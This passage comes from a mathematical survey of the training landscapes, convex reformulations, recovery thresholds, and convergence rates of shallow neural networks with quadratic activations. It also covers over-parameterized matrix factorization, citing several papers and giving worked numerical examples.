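The theorem covers only the training loss. In *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020) study when the training loss has no spurious minima for networks of this width trained on the outputs of a narrower "teacher" network. Every local minimum is global at this width, so by "spurious" they must mean networks that fit the training data without matching the teacher. The next section discusses these.

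### Fewer units than inputs

**Theorem (k < d).** Suppose k(k + 1)/2 > m. Draw a random positive semidefinite matrix C with ‖C‖ ≤ δ from any distribution that has a density. Then, for any data and any loss of the kind above, the landscape of

L(Y) + ⟨C, YYᵀ⟩

is benign with probability one.

The proof follows the dimension count for SDPs. At a critical point SY = 0, where

S = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ + (λ/2)I + C

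and vᵢ is the derivative of ℓ at example i, divided by m. The derivatives vᵢ take the place of the Lagrange multipliers, and the random matrix C takes the place of the generic cost matrix. The fixed term (λ/2)I shifts the set of bad matrices C without adding to its dimension, so the count comes out as before. With probability one, every critical point is rank-deficient, and the lemma does the rest.

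Bhojanapalli and colleagues applied the same idea to penalised SDPs at about the same time, and Du and Lee describe the mathematics as similar.

The random term changes the optimal loss very little. Let Ŷ minimise the perturbed loss and Y* the original one. Because C has no negative eigenvalues,

L(Ŷ) ≤ L(Ŷ) + ⟨C, ŶŶᵀ⟩ ≤ L(Y*) + ⟨C, Y*Y*ᵀ⟩ ≤ L(Y*) + δ‖Y*‖²

If ℓ is never negative, weight decay bounds the last term, since (λ/2)‖Y*‖² ≤ L(Y*) ≤ L(0). The extra loss is then at most 2δ/λ times L(0), the loss of a network that always outputs zero. With δ = λ/200, that is at most 1 per cent of L(0). Weight decay and the random term add up to ⟨(λ/2)I + C, YYᵀ⟩, which is weight decay whose strength varies slightly with direction.

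For d = 100, the two theorems require the following widths:

| Training examples m | Smallest k with k(k + 1)/2 > m | Width needed for k ≥ d |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 89 | 100 |
| 5,050 | 101 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 100 |

The number of free entries in X is d(d + 1)/2, which is 5,050 when d = 100. Once m reaches that number, the condition k ≥ d requires fewer units than the theorem with the random term, and it needs no random term. For 60,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784 and the theorem with the random term requires 346 units. Du and Lee contrast their condition with earlier results for other networks, which required a hidden layer at least as wide as the number of training examples.

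### What happens without the random term

The theorem for k < d concerns the perturbed loss, and accounts of it often leave this out. Du and Lee's abstract states that k ≥ √(2m) enables local search to find a global optimum, without mentioning the perturbation. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) cites the result as showing that the unperturbed loss has no spurious local minima at this width.

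The random term is unnecessary when the inputs are linearly independent, which requires m ≤ d, and there is no weight decay. The vectors zᵢ = Yᵀxᵢ can then take any values independently of one another, and example i contributes ℓ(‖zᵢ‖², bᵢ), which depends only on zᵢ. The loss therefore splits into m separate problems, each of which is benign, and a single hidden unit is enough.

In general, the unperturbed loss can have spurious second-order critical points. The eight-vertex Max-Cut example from an earlier section can be adapted to show this. Take d = 12, k = 6, no weight decay and the loss ½Σᵢ(output − label)², with 19 training examples:

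- the 12 coordinate vectors e₁, …, e₁₂, each with label 1
- the six sums eᵢ + eᵢ₊₆, each with label −1
- the all-ones vector divided by √12, with label 2.16.

Here k(k + 1)/2 = 21 exceeds m = 19. Let Y = [I; −I]. The network's outputs are 1 on the coordinate vectors and 0 on the other seven inputs. Multiplying each error by xᵢxᵢᵀ and adding up gives

S = [[M, M], [M, M]], M = I − 0.18·**11**ᵀ

so SY = 0 and Y is a critical point. Let G be the sum of the upper and lower halves of a direction D, with columns g₁, …, g₆, and let gⱼⱼ be the j-th entry of gⱼ. The curvature along D is at least

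2 Σⱼ (gⱼᵀMgⱼ + gⱼⱼ²)

where the second term comes from the coordinate vectors, whose outputs change when the rows of Y change length. Adding 1 to any one diagonal entry of M makes it positive definite, so no direction has negative curvature. But S has a negative eigenvalue in the direction **1**, so X is not optimal. By the Barvinok-Pataki bound, some optimal matrix has rank at most 5, which six units can represent, so Y is spurious.

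In this example, the loss at Y is 5.333, only slightly above the minimum of 5.325. The example shows that the theorem is false for some data if C is removed. It does not show whether the unperturbed loss is benign for typical data, or how large the excess loss can be.

### Networks that can output negative values

A sum of squares is never negative, so a network whose output weights are all 1 cannot output a negative number. Both theorems guarantee the best network of this type, which may still fit the target poorly. Suppose the target is x₁² − x₂² and the inputs are standard Gaussian. A network that always outputs zero has an average squared error of 4. The best network with output weights of 1 outputs (2/3)x₁² and has an error of about 2.67, whatever its width.

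Soltanolkotabi and colleagues avoid the restriction by fixing output weights of both signs. If at least d are positive and at least d are negative, so that k ≥ 2d, the squared loss has a benign landscape for any data. The spare-column argument gives a short proof. Absorb the size of each output weight into the hidden weights, and let Y₊ and Y₋ contain the columns with positive and negative output weights. The network then computes xᵀXx with

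X = Y₊Y₊ᵀ − Y₋Y₋ᵀ

At a critical point, SY₊ = 0 and SY₋ = 0, where S = ∇φ(X). If Y₊ has rank d, then S = 0. If Y₊ has lower rank, then S has no negative eigenvalue at a second-order critical point. The same reasoning for Y₋ shows that S has no positive eigenvalue. Therefore S = 0, and X minimises φ over all symmetric matrices because φ is convex. This proof works for any smooth convex loss.

The factor of 2 comes from not knowing in advance how many eigenvalues of the best matrix are negative. With d = 100, the theorem requires 200 units, which covers every case from all 100 eigenvalues positive to all 100 negative. For almost every set of inputs, the global minimum has zero loss for any labels when m lies between d and a constant times d². The matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ are then linearly independent, so for any list of labels there is a symmetric X that produces it.

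If the labels come from a teacher network whose output weights all have one sign, and whose hidden weights have full rank d, Soltanolkotabi and colleagues need only k ≥ d units of that sign. For Gaussian inputs they also bound the loss at approximate second-order critical points. Let T be the trace of the teacher's matrix, and set every output weight to 1. Suppose the gradient has length at most ε and no curvature is below −ε. If k > d and m lies between constant multiples of d log d and d², then with high probability the loss is at most

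ε·max(√(1 + 14T), 4ε) + εT/2

For T = 1 and ε = 0.001, that is about 0.004. This is stronger than the theorem for arbitrary data, which gives no lower limit on the size of the negative curvature at a saddle.

### Training the output weights as well

In ordinary networks, training also adjusts the output weights a₁, …, aₖ. The output is then xᵀXx with X = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ, which can be any symmetric matrix of rank at most k. Training the output weights can lead to spurious local minima at any width, as Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann (2020) show with an example in *Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks*. Suppose the target matrix is positive definite, so every nonzero input has a positive label. If all the hidden weights are zero and all the output weights are negative, the network outputs zero. Nearby networks also have negative output weights, so they output zero or less and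 fit no better, which makes this point a spurious local minimum.

It can still be escaped without raising the loss, though. When the hidden weights are zero, the output weights can change without affecting the loss, and once some of them are positive, the loss can be reduced. Venturi and colleagues therefore study whether the loss has spurious valleys. A spurious valley is a connected component of the set {L ≤ c}, for some level c, that contains no global minimum. If there are none, every starting point has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises.

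They proved that the squared loss has no spurious valleys when k ≥ 2d + 1, for any data distribution. When k ≤ d − 1, some distributions create valleys that are arbitrarily bad. Kazemipour and colleagues listed the widths from d to 2d as an open question. Arjevani and colleagues have since proved that there are no spurious valleys when k ≥ d, for any smooth convex loss, so the exact threshold is width d.

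Their proof draws a straight line from a matrix S₁ in the supposed valley to a matrix S₂ with lower loss. Since φ is convex, the loss falls along this segment until it is below the level of the valley. On almost every such segment the eigenvalues stay distinct, so they and the eigenvectors change continuously. The hidden and output weights can follow them, because k ≥ d units can represent every symmetric matrix. This gives a path of weights that leaves the valley, which contradicts its definition.

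Even if such a path exists, gradient descent may not follow it. Arjevani and colleagues show that gradient flow on this loss keeps aⱼ² − ½‖wⱼ‖² constant for every unit. If this quantity starts positive, aⱼ can never reach zero, so its sign never changes. When every unit starts this way with a positive output weight and the target matrix is negative definite, gradient flow never reaches the global minimum. The set of such starting points has positive volume at every network width.

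For example, take one input and one unit, with the target −x² and the loss (aw² + 1)². Starting from a = 1 and w = 0.5, gradient flow shrinks w to zero, and a settles at √0.875 ≈ 0.94. The loss there is 1, whereas a = −1 and w = 1 would give a loss of 0.

Arjevani and colleagues point out that random signs are unlikely to all be wrong in a wide network. With 100 units, the probability is below 10⁻³⁰. But a network can also fail with only some of its signs wrong, because X has at most as many negative eigenvalues as there are negative output weights. If d = k = 100 and the signs are random and fixed, about 50 output weights are negative, so the network cannot represent a negative definite target, which has 100 negative eigenvalues. With 300 units, about 150 are negative and the problem almost always disappears. The absence of spurious valleys at k = d is therefore little guide to how gradient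 descent behaves when the signs are random and fixed.

Kazemipour and colleagues instead add a term α‖x‖², with α trainable, to the network's output. They prove that for k ≥ d, gradient descent with small steps from a random start then reaches a global minimum with probability one. In their analysis, a run can get stuck only where S has no negative eigenvalues or no positive ones. At such a point the derivative with respect to α must also be zero, which means trace(S) = 0. Eigenvalues that all have the same sign and sum to zero must all be zero, so S = 0 and the point is a global minimum. If all inputs have the same length, the extra term is a trainable constant, so the paper also presents the result as an argument for normalising the data. Their other remedy is a large penalty that keeps the hidden weights close to orthogonal.

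### Solving the convex problem directly

The loss is convex in X, so one can optimise X directly instead of running gradient descent on the weights. With squared loss, no weight decay and trainable output weights, finding the best symmetric X is ordinary linear regression on the products of pairs of input coordinates. An eigendecomposition then turns X into a network with at most d units, one per nonzero eigenvalue.

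Bartan and Pilanci (2021), in *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*, extend this to regularised networks. Their convex problem is

minimise Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢᵀXxᵢ, bᵢ) + β‖X‖_* over all symmetric X

where the nuclear norm ‖X‖_* is the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues. It is a convex function and can be handled by an SDP solver. Bartan and Pilanci prove that its solution is also the best network with trainable output weights, provided that k is at least the rank of the solution and that training penalises the cubes of the weights, |aⱼ|³ + ‖wⱼ‖³, with a suitable constant.

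The cubes matter because multiplying wⱼ by √t and dividing aⱼ by t leaves the output unchanged, so an optimal network uses the scaling with the smallest penalty. For the cubic penalty, that minimum is proportional to |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖², the size of the unit's contribution to X. For ordinary weight decay on both layers, aⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖², it is proportional to the contribution to the power 2/3, which is not convex and favours a few strong units over many weak ones. Up to a constant factor, one unit with contribution 1 has a penalty of 1, while two units with contribution ½ have a total penalty of about 1.26. Bartan and Pilanci prove, by a reduction from phase retrieval, that training with weight decay is NP-hard in the limit of small β.

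If the output weights are fixed at 1 and −1 and there are at least d units of each sign, the landscape stays benign when weight decay is added to the hidden weights. The proof for mixed signs still works, with S + (λ/2)I and (λ/2)I − S in place of S and −S. The penalty is (λ/2)(‖Y₊‖² + ‖Y₋‖²), which equals (λ/2)(trace(X₊) + trace(X₋)), where X₊ = Y₊Y₊ᵀ and X₋ = Y₋Y₋ᵀ. For a given difference X = X₊ − X₋, the smallest possible sum of the two traces is ‖X‖_*. Gradient descent therefore minimises the same nuclear-norm objective that Bartan and Pilanci give to a convex solver, with β matched to λ.

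In 2021, Bartan and Pilanci trained both layers of a network on 100 examples with 10 inputs, labelled by a teacher with 10 units. Stochastic gradient descent stopped at local minima in some runs, while the convex solver found the optimum in much less time. The experiment is small, and solving for X directly requires storing d(d + 1)/2 unknowns. But factoring X reduces storage only slightly at the widths these theorems need. For d = 100 and m = 1,000, 45 units have 4,500 weights, against 5,050 unknowns in X. For the 60,000 images, 346 units have about 271,000 weights, against about 308,000 unknowns. The theorems are therefore more useful for explaining why gradient descent succeeds than for reducing storage.

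### Narrow networks depend on the data distribution

Below width d, the distribution of the inputs affects the landscape. Arjevani and colleagues study a network with trainable output weights that learns from a teacher matrix with d distinct, nonzero eigenvalues. For Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, they list every critical point. Each critical point of rank r has r of the teacher's eigenvectors, with their eigenvalues each shifted by S/(r + 2), where S is the sum of the teacher's other eigenvalues. The shift partly makes up for the lost trace, which the Gaussian error formula penalises.

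In the experiment, the teacher has five inputs and eigenvalues −4, −2, 1, 3 and 5, and the student has three units. At the global minimum, the student keeps −4, 3 and 5, each shifted by −0.2, with an error of 10.4. At another local minimum, it keeps −4, −2 and 5, each shifted by 0.8, with an error of 26.4. To reach the global minimum from there, a unit's output weight would have to change from negative to positive, and the loss rises on the way.

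Arjevani and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent 1,000 times on 50,000 Gaussian inputs. The formula predicts 25 nonzero critical points, six of which are local minima among matrices of their own rank. The runs ended close to four of these six.

If the inputs are independent but not Gaussian, the best rank-one approximation problem can have (3ᵈ − 1)/2 critical points, compared with d in the Gaussian case. For d = 10, that is 29,524 instead of 10. Arjevani and colleagues prove this for some distributions and a positive-measure set of teachers. When they repeated the experiment with inputs drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] and the same training settings, the 1,000 runs ended at 42 distinct networks instead of five. Part of the spread could come from slower convergence, since inputs of this size give much smaller gradients. Still, landscape results for narrow networks that assume Gaussian data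 may not carry over to other data.

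## Does a quadratic network trained to its global minimum learn the right function?

A quadratic network trained to its global minimum does not always learn the right function. With enough hidden units, gradient descent reaches the lowest possible training loss, but many different matrices X may share that loss and give different outputs on new inputs. To study when training finds the right one, researchers generate the labels with a quadratic teacher network, whose matrix X* has rank r*. The trained network, or student, recovers the teacher if X = X*. The test error is the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs on new inputs. For standard Gaussian inputs, it equals 2‖E‖² + trace(E)², as in the previous section, with E = X − X*.

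### A bound that does not depend on width

Du and Lee bounded the gap between a quadratic network's training loss and its expected loss on new inputs. Their bound depends on the trace of X, which weight decay limits, but not on the number of hidden units. As in the previous section, if ℓ is never negative, the trace at a global minimum is at most R = 2L(0)/λ, where L(0) is the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

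The standard way to bound such a gap is to measure how well the networks could fit pure noise. Give each example a random sign εᵢ = ±1. The best correlation a network can achieve with these signs is the largest value of ⟨M, X⟩, where

M = (1/m) Σᵢ εᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

Over all positive semidefinite X with trace at most R, that value is R times the largest eigenvalue of M. For Gaussian inputs and m ≥ d, this eigenvalue is of order √(d/m). If the slope of ℓ is bounded, the gap is therefore at most a constant times R√(d/m). With d = 100 and m = 10,000, √(d/m) is 0.1, regardless of the number of hidden units.

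The bound is useful only if R is small. A teacher with a single unit whose weight vector has length 1 has trace 1, so somewhat more than d examples are enough. If X* is the identity matrix, the trace is d, and the bound is of order d√(d/m). The teacher's outputs vary by only about √(2d) from one input to another, so the bound is uninformative until m is of order d².

### When fitting the data forces the right answer

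Without label noise or weight decay, a student that fits all the data satisfies ⟨xᵢxᵢᵀ, X − X*⟩ = 0 for every example. If the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ span the space of symmetric matrices, then X = X*. This space has dimension d(d + 1)/2, so spanning it requires at least that many examples. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, proved that this number is also sufficient, with probability one, when the inputs have a continuous distribution. This holds for any student width, so even a student much wider than the teacher learns the teacher's function.

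With fewer than d(d+1)/2 examples, some nonzero symmetric matrix D satisfies ⟨xᵢxᵢᵀ, D⟩ = 0 for every i. If X* has full rank d, then for small t the matrix X* + tD has no negative eigenvalues and fits the data perfectly. For example, let d = 2 and X* = I, with inputs e₁ and e₂, both labelled 1. Any matrix with ones on the diagonal and ρ off the diagonal, where −1 ≤ ρ ≤ 1, fits both labels and has test error 4ρ². Adding a third input, e₁ + e₂ with label 2, forces ρ = 0.

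Soltanolkotabi and colleagues showed that approximate second-order critical points have low training loss when m is below a small constant times d². As Gamarnik and colleagues point out, this range lies below d(d + 1)/2, so a network can fit the training data from a full-rank teacher perfectly and still generalise badly.

### An energy barrier around singular matrices

Gamarnik and colleagues also found a region of the landscape with no saddles. Suppose X* has full rank with smallest eigenvalue s, and X is rank-deficient, so that Xu = 0 for some unit vector u. Then uᵀX*u ≥ s, so ‖E‖ ≥ s, and for Gaussian inputs the test error is at least 2s². This lower bound, called the energy barrier, is nearly tight, because removing the smallest eigenvalue from X* gives a rank-deficient matrix with test error 3s². With polynomially many examples, the training loss of every rank-deficient matrix is also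 at least s², with high probability.

Below the barrier, every Y has rank d, so the critical point condition SY = 0 implies S = 0, and every critical point is a global minimum. Gradient descent that starts there with a small enough step therefore encounters no saddle points. Gamarnik and colleagues proved that it comes close to X* in a number of steps polynomial in d and in the inverse of the target accuracy. Their proof that X itself is close to X* requires more than d¹⁸ examples, though they expect the exponent can be lowered.

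The theorem depends on starting below the barrier. Gamarnik and colleagues show how to do this when the teacher has k units with random weights of variance 1 and k is larger than a constant times d². X* is then close to k times the identity, and the student starts at kI. The initial test error is about 2kd² and the barrier is about 2k², which explains the condition on k. But this start is already almost correct, since kI differs from X* by only about 10 per cent when d = 100 and k = 10,000. The result therefore gives little information about runs that start far from the teacher. The barrier also vanishes if the teacher has fewer than d units.

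### Narrow teachers need fewer examples

If r* is less than d, restricting X to positive semidefinite matrices helps identify the teacher, because the error X − X* can then have at most r* negative eigenvalues. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues used this to ask when X* is the only matrix with zero training loss. They call any other matrix with zero loss a "spurious" minimum, in the sense explained in the previous section.

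For r* = 1, Gaussian inputs and a student with k ≥ d, they proved that the critical number of examples m is 2d. If m/d is at most 2, the probability that other zero-loss matrices exist tends to one as d grows. If m/d is above 2, the probability that X* is the only zero-loss matrix stays positive, though the theorem does not show that it tends to one.

The proof starts from the eigenvector v of X − X* with a negative eigenvalue. X fits an input x only if x lies on the surface of a certain elliptical double cone around v. If X fits every input, flipping the signs of some inputs puts them all on the surface of one convex cone, so none can lie strictly inside the cone that the others generate. Random inputs reliably fail this condition once there are more than 2d of them.

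For wider teachers, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues counted equations and unknowns heuristically, which gave a critical number of

d(r* + 1) − r*(r* + 1)/2

This is the number of free parameters in a positive semidefinite matrix of rank r* + 1. In simulations with d = 4, 8 and 16, gradient descent needed the number of examples given by the formula to recover the teacher. The experiments also traced low-loss paths from the student's initial weights to those of a one-unit teacher. With too few examples, the path reached zero training loss while the test error was still positive, then continued along a flat stretch to the teacher.

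Width helps gradient descent on this one-unit problem. A separate study found that gradient descent needs about 7d examples when the student has a single unit and 2d when it has at least d units. The best known polynomial-time algorithm needs 1.13d.

### The exact test error of wide networks

Recent work gives the test error itself, in the limit where the number of examples grows as d² and the widths grow as d:

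m = αd², k = κd, r* = κ*d

The networks in this work output xᵀXx − trace(X), where subtracting the trace makes the average output zero. The labels may include Gaussian noise of variance Δ, and the weights are scaled so that the eigenvalues of X* stay of order one.

Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, proved a formula for the global minimum when k ≥ d and weight decay is nonzero. They rewrite training as a convex problem in X, with weight decay as a nuclear-norm penalty. They then replace each matrix xᵢxᵢᵀ − I with a symmetric matrix with independent Gaussian entries, which earlier universality results justify in this limit. Finally, they analyse an algorithm whose fixed point is the minimum of the convex problem and whose error they can track exactly.

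The trained network behaves as if it had seen the teacher's matrix through noise:

X̂ = (X* + δG − qI)₊

Here G is a random symmetric Gaussian matrix with eigenvalues between −2 and 2, and the subscript means that negative eigenvalues become zero. Having finitely many examples produces the noise δG, and weight decay produces the shift q. The error is

‖X̂ − X*‖²/d = 2αδ² − Δ/2

To find δ and q, write q = λε, with λ in suitable units, and let J(δ, q) be the limit of ‖X̂‖²/d and Q* the limit of ‖X*‖²/d. Two equations then determine δ and ε:

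4αδ − δ/ε = ∂J/∂δ

Q* + Δ/2 + 2αδ² − δ²/ε = J − q ∂J/∂q

In the formula, the width k only changes the scale of λ, so a network with a million units has the same test error as one with d units if weight decay is matched. Because the landscape is benign for k ≥ d, the formula also describes gradient descent once it has converged. In simulations with r* = 0.2d, the test errors from gradient descent at d = 300 and from a convex solver at d = 50 and 100 closely matched the predictions.

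### Recovery comes before uniqueness

Two thresholds follow from these equations when the labels have no noise. Above the interpolation threshold, X* is the only positive semidefinite matrix that fits the data. For r* ≤ d, this happens at

m = (d² + 2r*d − r*²)/4

Above the recovery threshold, training with very small weight decay finds X*, even if other matrices also fit. Weight decay selects the fitting matrix with the smallest trace, and that matrix is X* once

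α = κ* − κ*²/2 + ½(1 − κ*)² ∫ x(x − h) σ(x) dx

where σ(x) = √(4 − x²)/(2π) is the semicircle density, the integral runs from h to 2, and h solves ∫(x − h) σ(x) dx = hκ*/(1 − κ*) over the same range. Erba and colleagues derived both thresholds by expanding the equations of their theorem, which is less rigorous than the theorem itself, but the recovery threshold agrees with earlier results on trace minimisation.

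For d = 100 the formulas give the following numbers of examples, rounded to the nearest ten:

| Teacher rank r* | Free parameters of X* | Recovery | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 950 | 1,580 | 2,980 |
| 20 | 1,800 | 2,560 | 3,400 |
| 50 | 3,750 | 4,220 | 4,380 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

For teachers much narrower than d, the test error has a closed form. Let a = m/(r*d). With no noise and vanishing weight decay, the error relative to a network that always outputs zero is 1 for a ≤ 1/2, zero for a ≥ 3, and in between

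(2a/9)(4 − √(6a − 2))²

At a = 1 this is 0.89, and at a = 2 it is 0.31.

Erba and colleagues conclude that the heuristic count of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues is wrong when r* grows in proportion to d. For d = 100 and r* = 20, the count gives 1,890 examples, well below 3,400. Part of the difference arises because centring hides the trace of X*. If X* = 0, d plain labels force X to be zero, whereas centred labels only require xᵢᵀXxᵢ = trace(X). This means the inputs lie on an ellipsoid, which is possible for up to about d²/4 random inputs.

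The count is also too low for plain outputs. With r* = 20 and 2,000 examples, the matrices that fit the centred labels include some with a smaller trace than X* and some with a larger one. A weighted average of one of each, chosen so that its trace equals that of X*, also fits the plain labels but differs from X*. The simulations could not have revealed this problem because they used d = 16 and r* = 4, where the count gives 70 examples and the recovery formula gives about 75.

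### Gradient flow in narrower networks

For k < d the problem is no longer convex in X, because X can have rank at most k. Erba and colleagues' theorem still describes the global minimum if the matrix X̂ above has rank at most k, but it does not show that gradient descent finds it. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, studied the training path itself. Their derivation has three steps:

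1. They replace the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ − I by Gaussian ones throughout training. The universality results above cover only the final minimum, so for the whole path this is a conjecture. In simulations at d = 150, the two kinds of data gave similar training curves.
2. They use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics, to replace the training data by random noise whose statistics depend on the path. The resulting equations contain a memory of earlier weights. Some steps are not rigorous.
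3. They assume that this memory fades, so that late in training the noise is effectively constant. This is a physics ansatz, meaning a guess about the form of the solution that they then check for consistency and against simulations.

The remaining problem is gradient flow on the squared distance between YYᵀ and the noisy matrix X* + δG, plus weight decay. Martin and colleagues prove their results about this problem, which is a benign factorisation with an explicit solution. The flow ends at the matrix X̂ above, but with only the k largest positive eigenvalues kept.

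The width k matters only if X̂ has more than k positive eigenvalues. Let κ_min be the fraction of the eigenvalues of X* + δG that exceed q, computed for a network with k ≥ d. If k ≥ κ_min·d, gradient flow reaches the optimum of the convex problem. For d = 100, r* = 20, no noise and vanishing weight decay, this condition requires about 44 units at the recovery threshold of 2,560 examples. Du and Lee's condition, k(k + 1)/2 > m, requires 72 units, and their theorem also adds a random term to the loss.

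Below κ_min·d, the flow ends at a matrix of rank k with a higher regularised loss than the convex optimum. A network this narrow cannot represent the convex optimum, so the higher loss does not imply that the flow is trapped in a spurious minimum. To examine whether it is, Martin and colleagues added random noise to the training dynamics and let the noise shrink to zero. The resulting process concentrates on global minima for the given width and satisfies the same equations as gradient flow. The conclusion that gradient flow also reaches a global minimum for its width depends on assumptions like those of the third step. A stability analysis also found a few directions in which small disturbances grow with d, so the ansatz is less secure at these widths. In simulations at d = 100 with κ = 0.35 and κ* = 0.3, the predicted errors and eigenvalues still agreed closely with gradient descent.

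A narrower student can recover the teacher from fewer examples, provided k ≥ r*. The next table gives the recovery thresholds for d = 100 and r* = 20. The last column gives thresholds that Martin and colleagues conjectured from simulations without weight decay. Each is the smaller of the number of free parameters in a rank-k matrix and an interpolation threshold that depends on k.

| Hidden units k | Vanishing weight decay | No weight decay (conjecture) |
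|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 25 | 2,280 | 2,190 |
| 30 | 2,470 | 2,550 |
| 60 or more | 2,560 | 3,400 |

Extra units therefore increase the number of examples needed, but only up to a limit. Training with vanishing weight decay differs from training with none because it converges before λ goes to zero. With no weight decay and fewer examples than the interpolation threshold, the final network depends on the size of the initial weights. The next section covers small initial weights.

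### Label noise and double descent

With noisy labels, the interpolation threshold is the largest number of examples that the network can fit exactly. For wide students, this threshold falls from (d² + 2r*d − r*²)/4 towards d²/4 as the noise grows. Both values are below d(d + 1)/2, the number of free entries in X, because the network cannot use negative eigenvalues to fit the noise.

Just below this threshold, the network fits every noisy label and has little freedom in how it does so, which distorts X. With weak weight decay, the test error can therefore rise as m approaches the threshold and fall beyond it. This is double descent, which is more often plotted against model size than against the number of examples. Martin and colleagues found this peak in simulations, and their equations reproduce it. Stronger weight decay flattens the peak. At low noise there was no peak, and they could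 not determine exactly when it appears.

The test error can also fall and then rise during a single run. In simulations with κ = 0.4 and κ* = 0.3, the rise occurred even without label noise and was stronger with noise. In these cases, stopping early would have given a lower test error than training to the minimum.

### Teachers with many weak directions

A real target may have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, with no clear rank. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) studies teachers whose i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−γ), with γ > 1/2 and noisy labels. Its formula for the global minimum is again X̂ with only its k largest eigenvalues. For k < d, this is an unproved prediction from the replica method of statistical physics, and the paper also applies it outside the limit in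 which such equations are normally derived. The formula matched numerical training at d = 400, even for a single hidden unit.

With weak weight decay and m between d and d², the error goes through several stages as the width grows. The following rates ignore constant factors:

- A narrow network learns the k strongest directions and misses the rest. The sum of the missing squared eigenvalues is of order k^(1−2γ), so the error falls.
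- Once k exceeds (m/d)^(1/(2γ)), the additional units mostly fit label noise. The error is then of order dk/m, the number of weights divided by the number of examples, and it rises.
- At k ≈ m/d the network can fit every label, and the error peaks. Beyond this, it falls as m/(dk) and then levels off.

For d = 400, m = 40,000 and γ = 1.25, the best width is about 6 units, where the error is about 0.06 times that of a network that always outputs zero. This relative error peaks near 100 units and stays at around 0.6 from about 175 units onward. In this example, the second descent recovers little of the accuracy lost by fitting noise. With many fewer examples, the error on the plateau can be within a constant factor of the best narrow network's error.

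The damage can be avoided in three ways. Girardin and colleagues found that choosing the best width gives the same rate as the best possible estimator if weight decay is not too strong, and that tuning weight decay does too if the network is wide enough. The third way is to train at width d with weak weight decay and then keep only the largest eigenvalues of X. Apart from choosing how many to keep, this takes one training run, at a width where the landscape is benign.

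## How fast is gradient descent when the factor is wider than it needs to be?

Extra columns can remove spurious minima, but they often slow gradient descent near the optimum. When k = r*, the error in matrix sensing shrinks by a constant factor per step near the optimum (linear convergence). With even one extra column, the error after t steps typically shrinks only in proportion to 1/t (sublinear convergence). This slowdown applies at the widths that landscape theorems such as Zhang's recommend.

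### Why a spare column slows the descent

A one-variable example shows the effect. Gradient descent on x² multiplies x by 1 − 2η at each step. On x⁴ it multiplies x by 1 − 4ηx², which approaches 1 as x approaches 0. With η = 0.1 and a start at x = 1, the loss x² reaches 10⁻¹² in 62 steps, while x⁴ takes about 1.25 million.

The quartic x⁴ is the simplest over-parameterised factorisation, with φ(X) = X² and X = x². The optimal X is 0, which has rank 0, but the factor has one column. In general, if Y is a rank-deficient factor and w is a unit vector with Yw = 0, adding tuwᵀ to Y changes X = YYᵀ by only t²uuᵀ, so the curvature of the loss in that direction is 2uᵀ∇φ(X)u. At an optimum that fits noiseless data exactly, ∇φ(X) is zero, so the spare column that turns bad critical points into saddles also flattens the minimum, with zero curvature for every u and a loss that rises only as t⁴.

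The flatness disappears if ∇φ(X) is not zero at the optimum. With weight decay, the quartic becomes x⁴ + λx², and near zero each step multiplies x by about 1 − 2ηλ. Weight decay makes convergence linear again but shifts the solution away from X*. In a factorised SDP, the certificate S replaces ∇φ(X). If S has rank d − r*, as in the Max-Cut triangle, the curvature along uwᵀ is positive for every u outside the column space of Y, so spare columns don't cause this slowdown.

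For general factors, *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization with Global Optimality Certification* (Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang, 2022) reviews a bound that applies near the optimum when φ is smooth and strongly convex. One step of gradient descent multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − cηs, where c is a constant and s is the smallest eigenvalue of YᵀY. If k = r*, s stays close to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of X*. If k > r*, s tends to zero as Y approaches the optimum, so the guaranteed progress per step vanishes.

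### Proved rates for matrix sensing

Xiong, Ding and Du (2023), in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing*, proved that the slow rate is unavoidable for the symmetric form YYᵀ. If k > r* and gradient descent on ‖YYᵀ − X*‖² starts from a small Gaussian matrix of scale α, the squared error after t steps is eventually at least (α²/t)² with high probability, ignoring factors that depend on the dimension, the step size and X*. Earlier results together give an upper bound that also falls as 1/t².

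Convergence can be faster when the two factors are different. For single numbers u and v with target 0 and loss ½(uv)², gradient flow keeps u² − v² equal to a constant c. If c is positive, u tends to ±√c and v shrinks like e^(−ct), so convergence is linear. If c is zero, u and v have the same size and shrink as slowly as x does on the quartic.

Xiong and colleagues proved the corresponding result for UVᵀ in matrix sensing. From a small random start with k > r*, the squared error eventually falls like exp(−α²t), up to a constant in the exponent, if the measurements satisfy a strong restricted isometry condition. Writing a positive semidefinite X as UVᵀ can therefore be much faster than writing it as YYᵀ. But the rate is slow when α is small. In the example with η = 0.1, v takes about 2,300 steps to shrink tenfold when the imbalance c is 0.01, against about 22 steps when c = 1. Xiong and colleagues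 fix this by transforming the two factors once, near the optimum, to increase the imbalance, after which the rate no longer depends on α.

A common regulariser has the opposite effect. Many analyses add the penalty ⅛‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖² to keep the two factors balanced. For single numbers,

½(uv)² + ⅛(u² − v²)² = ⅛(u² + v²)²

which is a quartic in the length of (u, v), so the slow rate returns.

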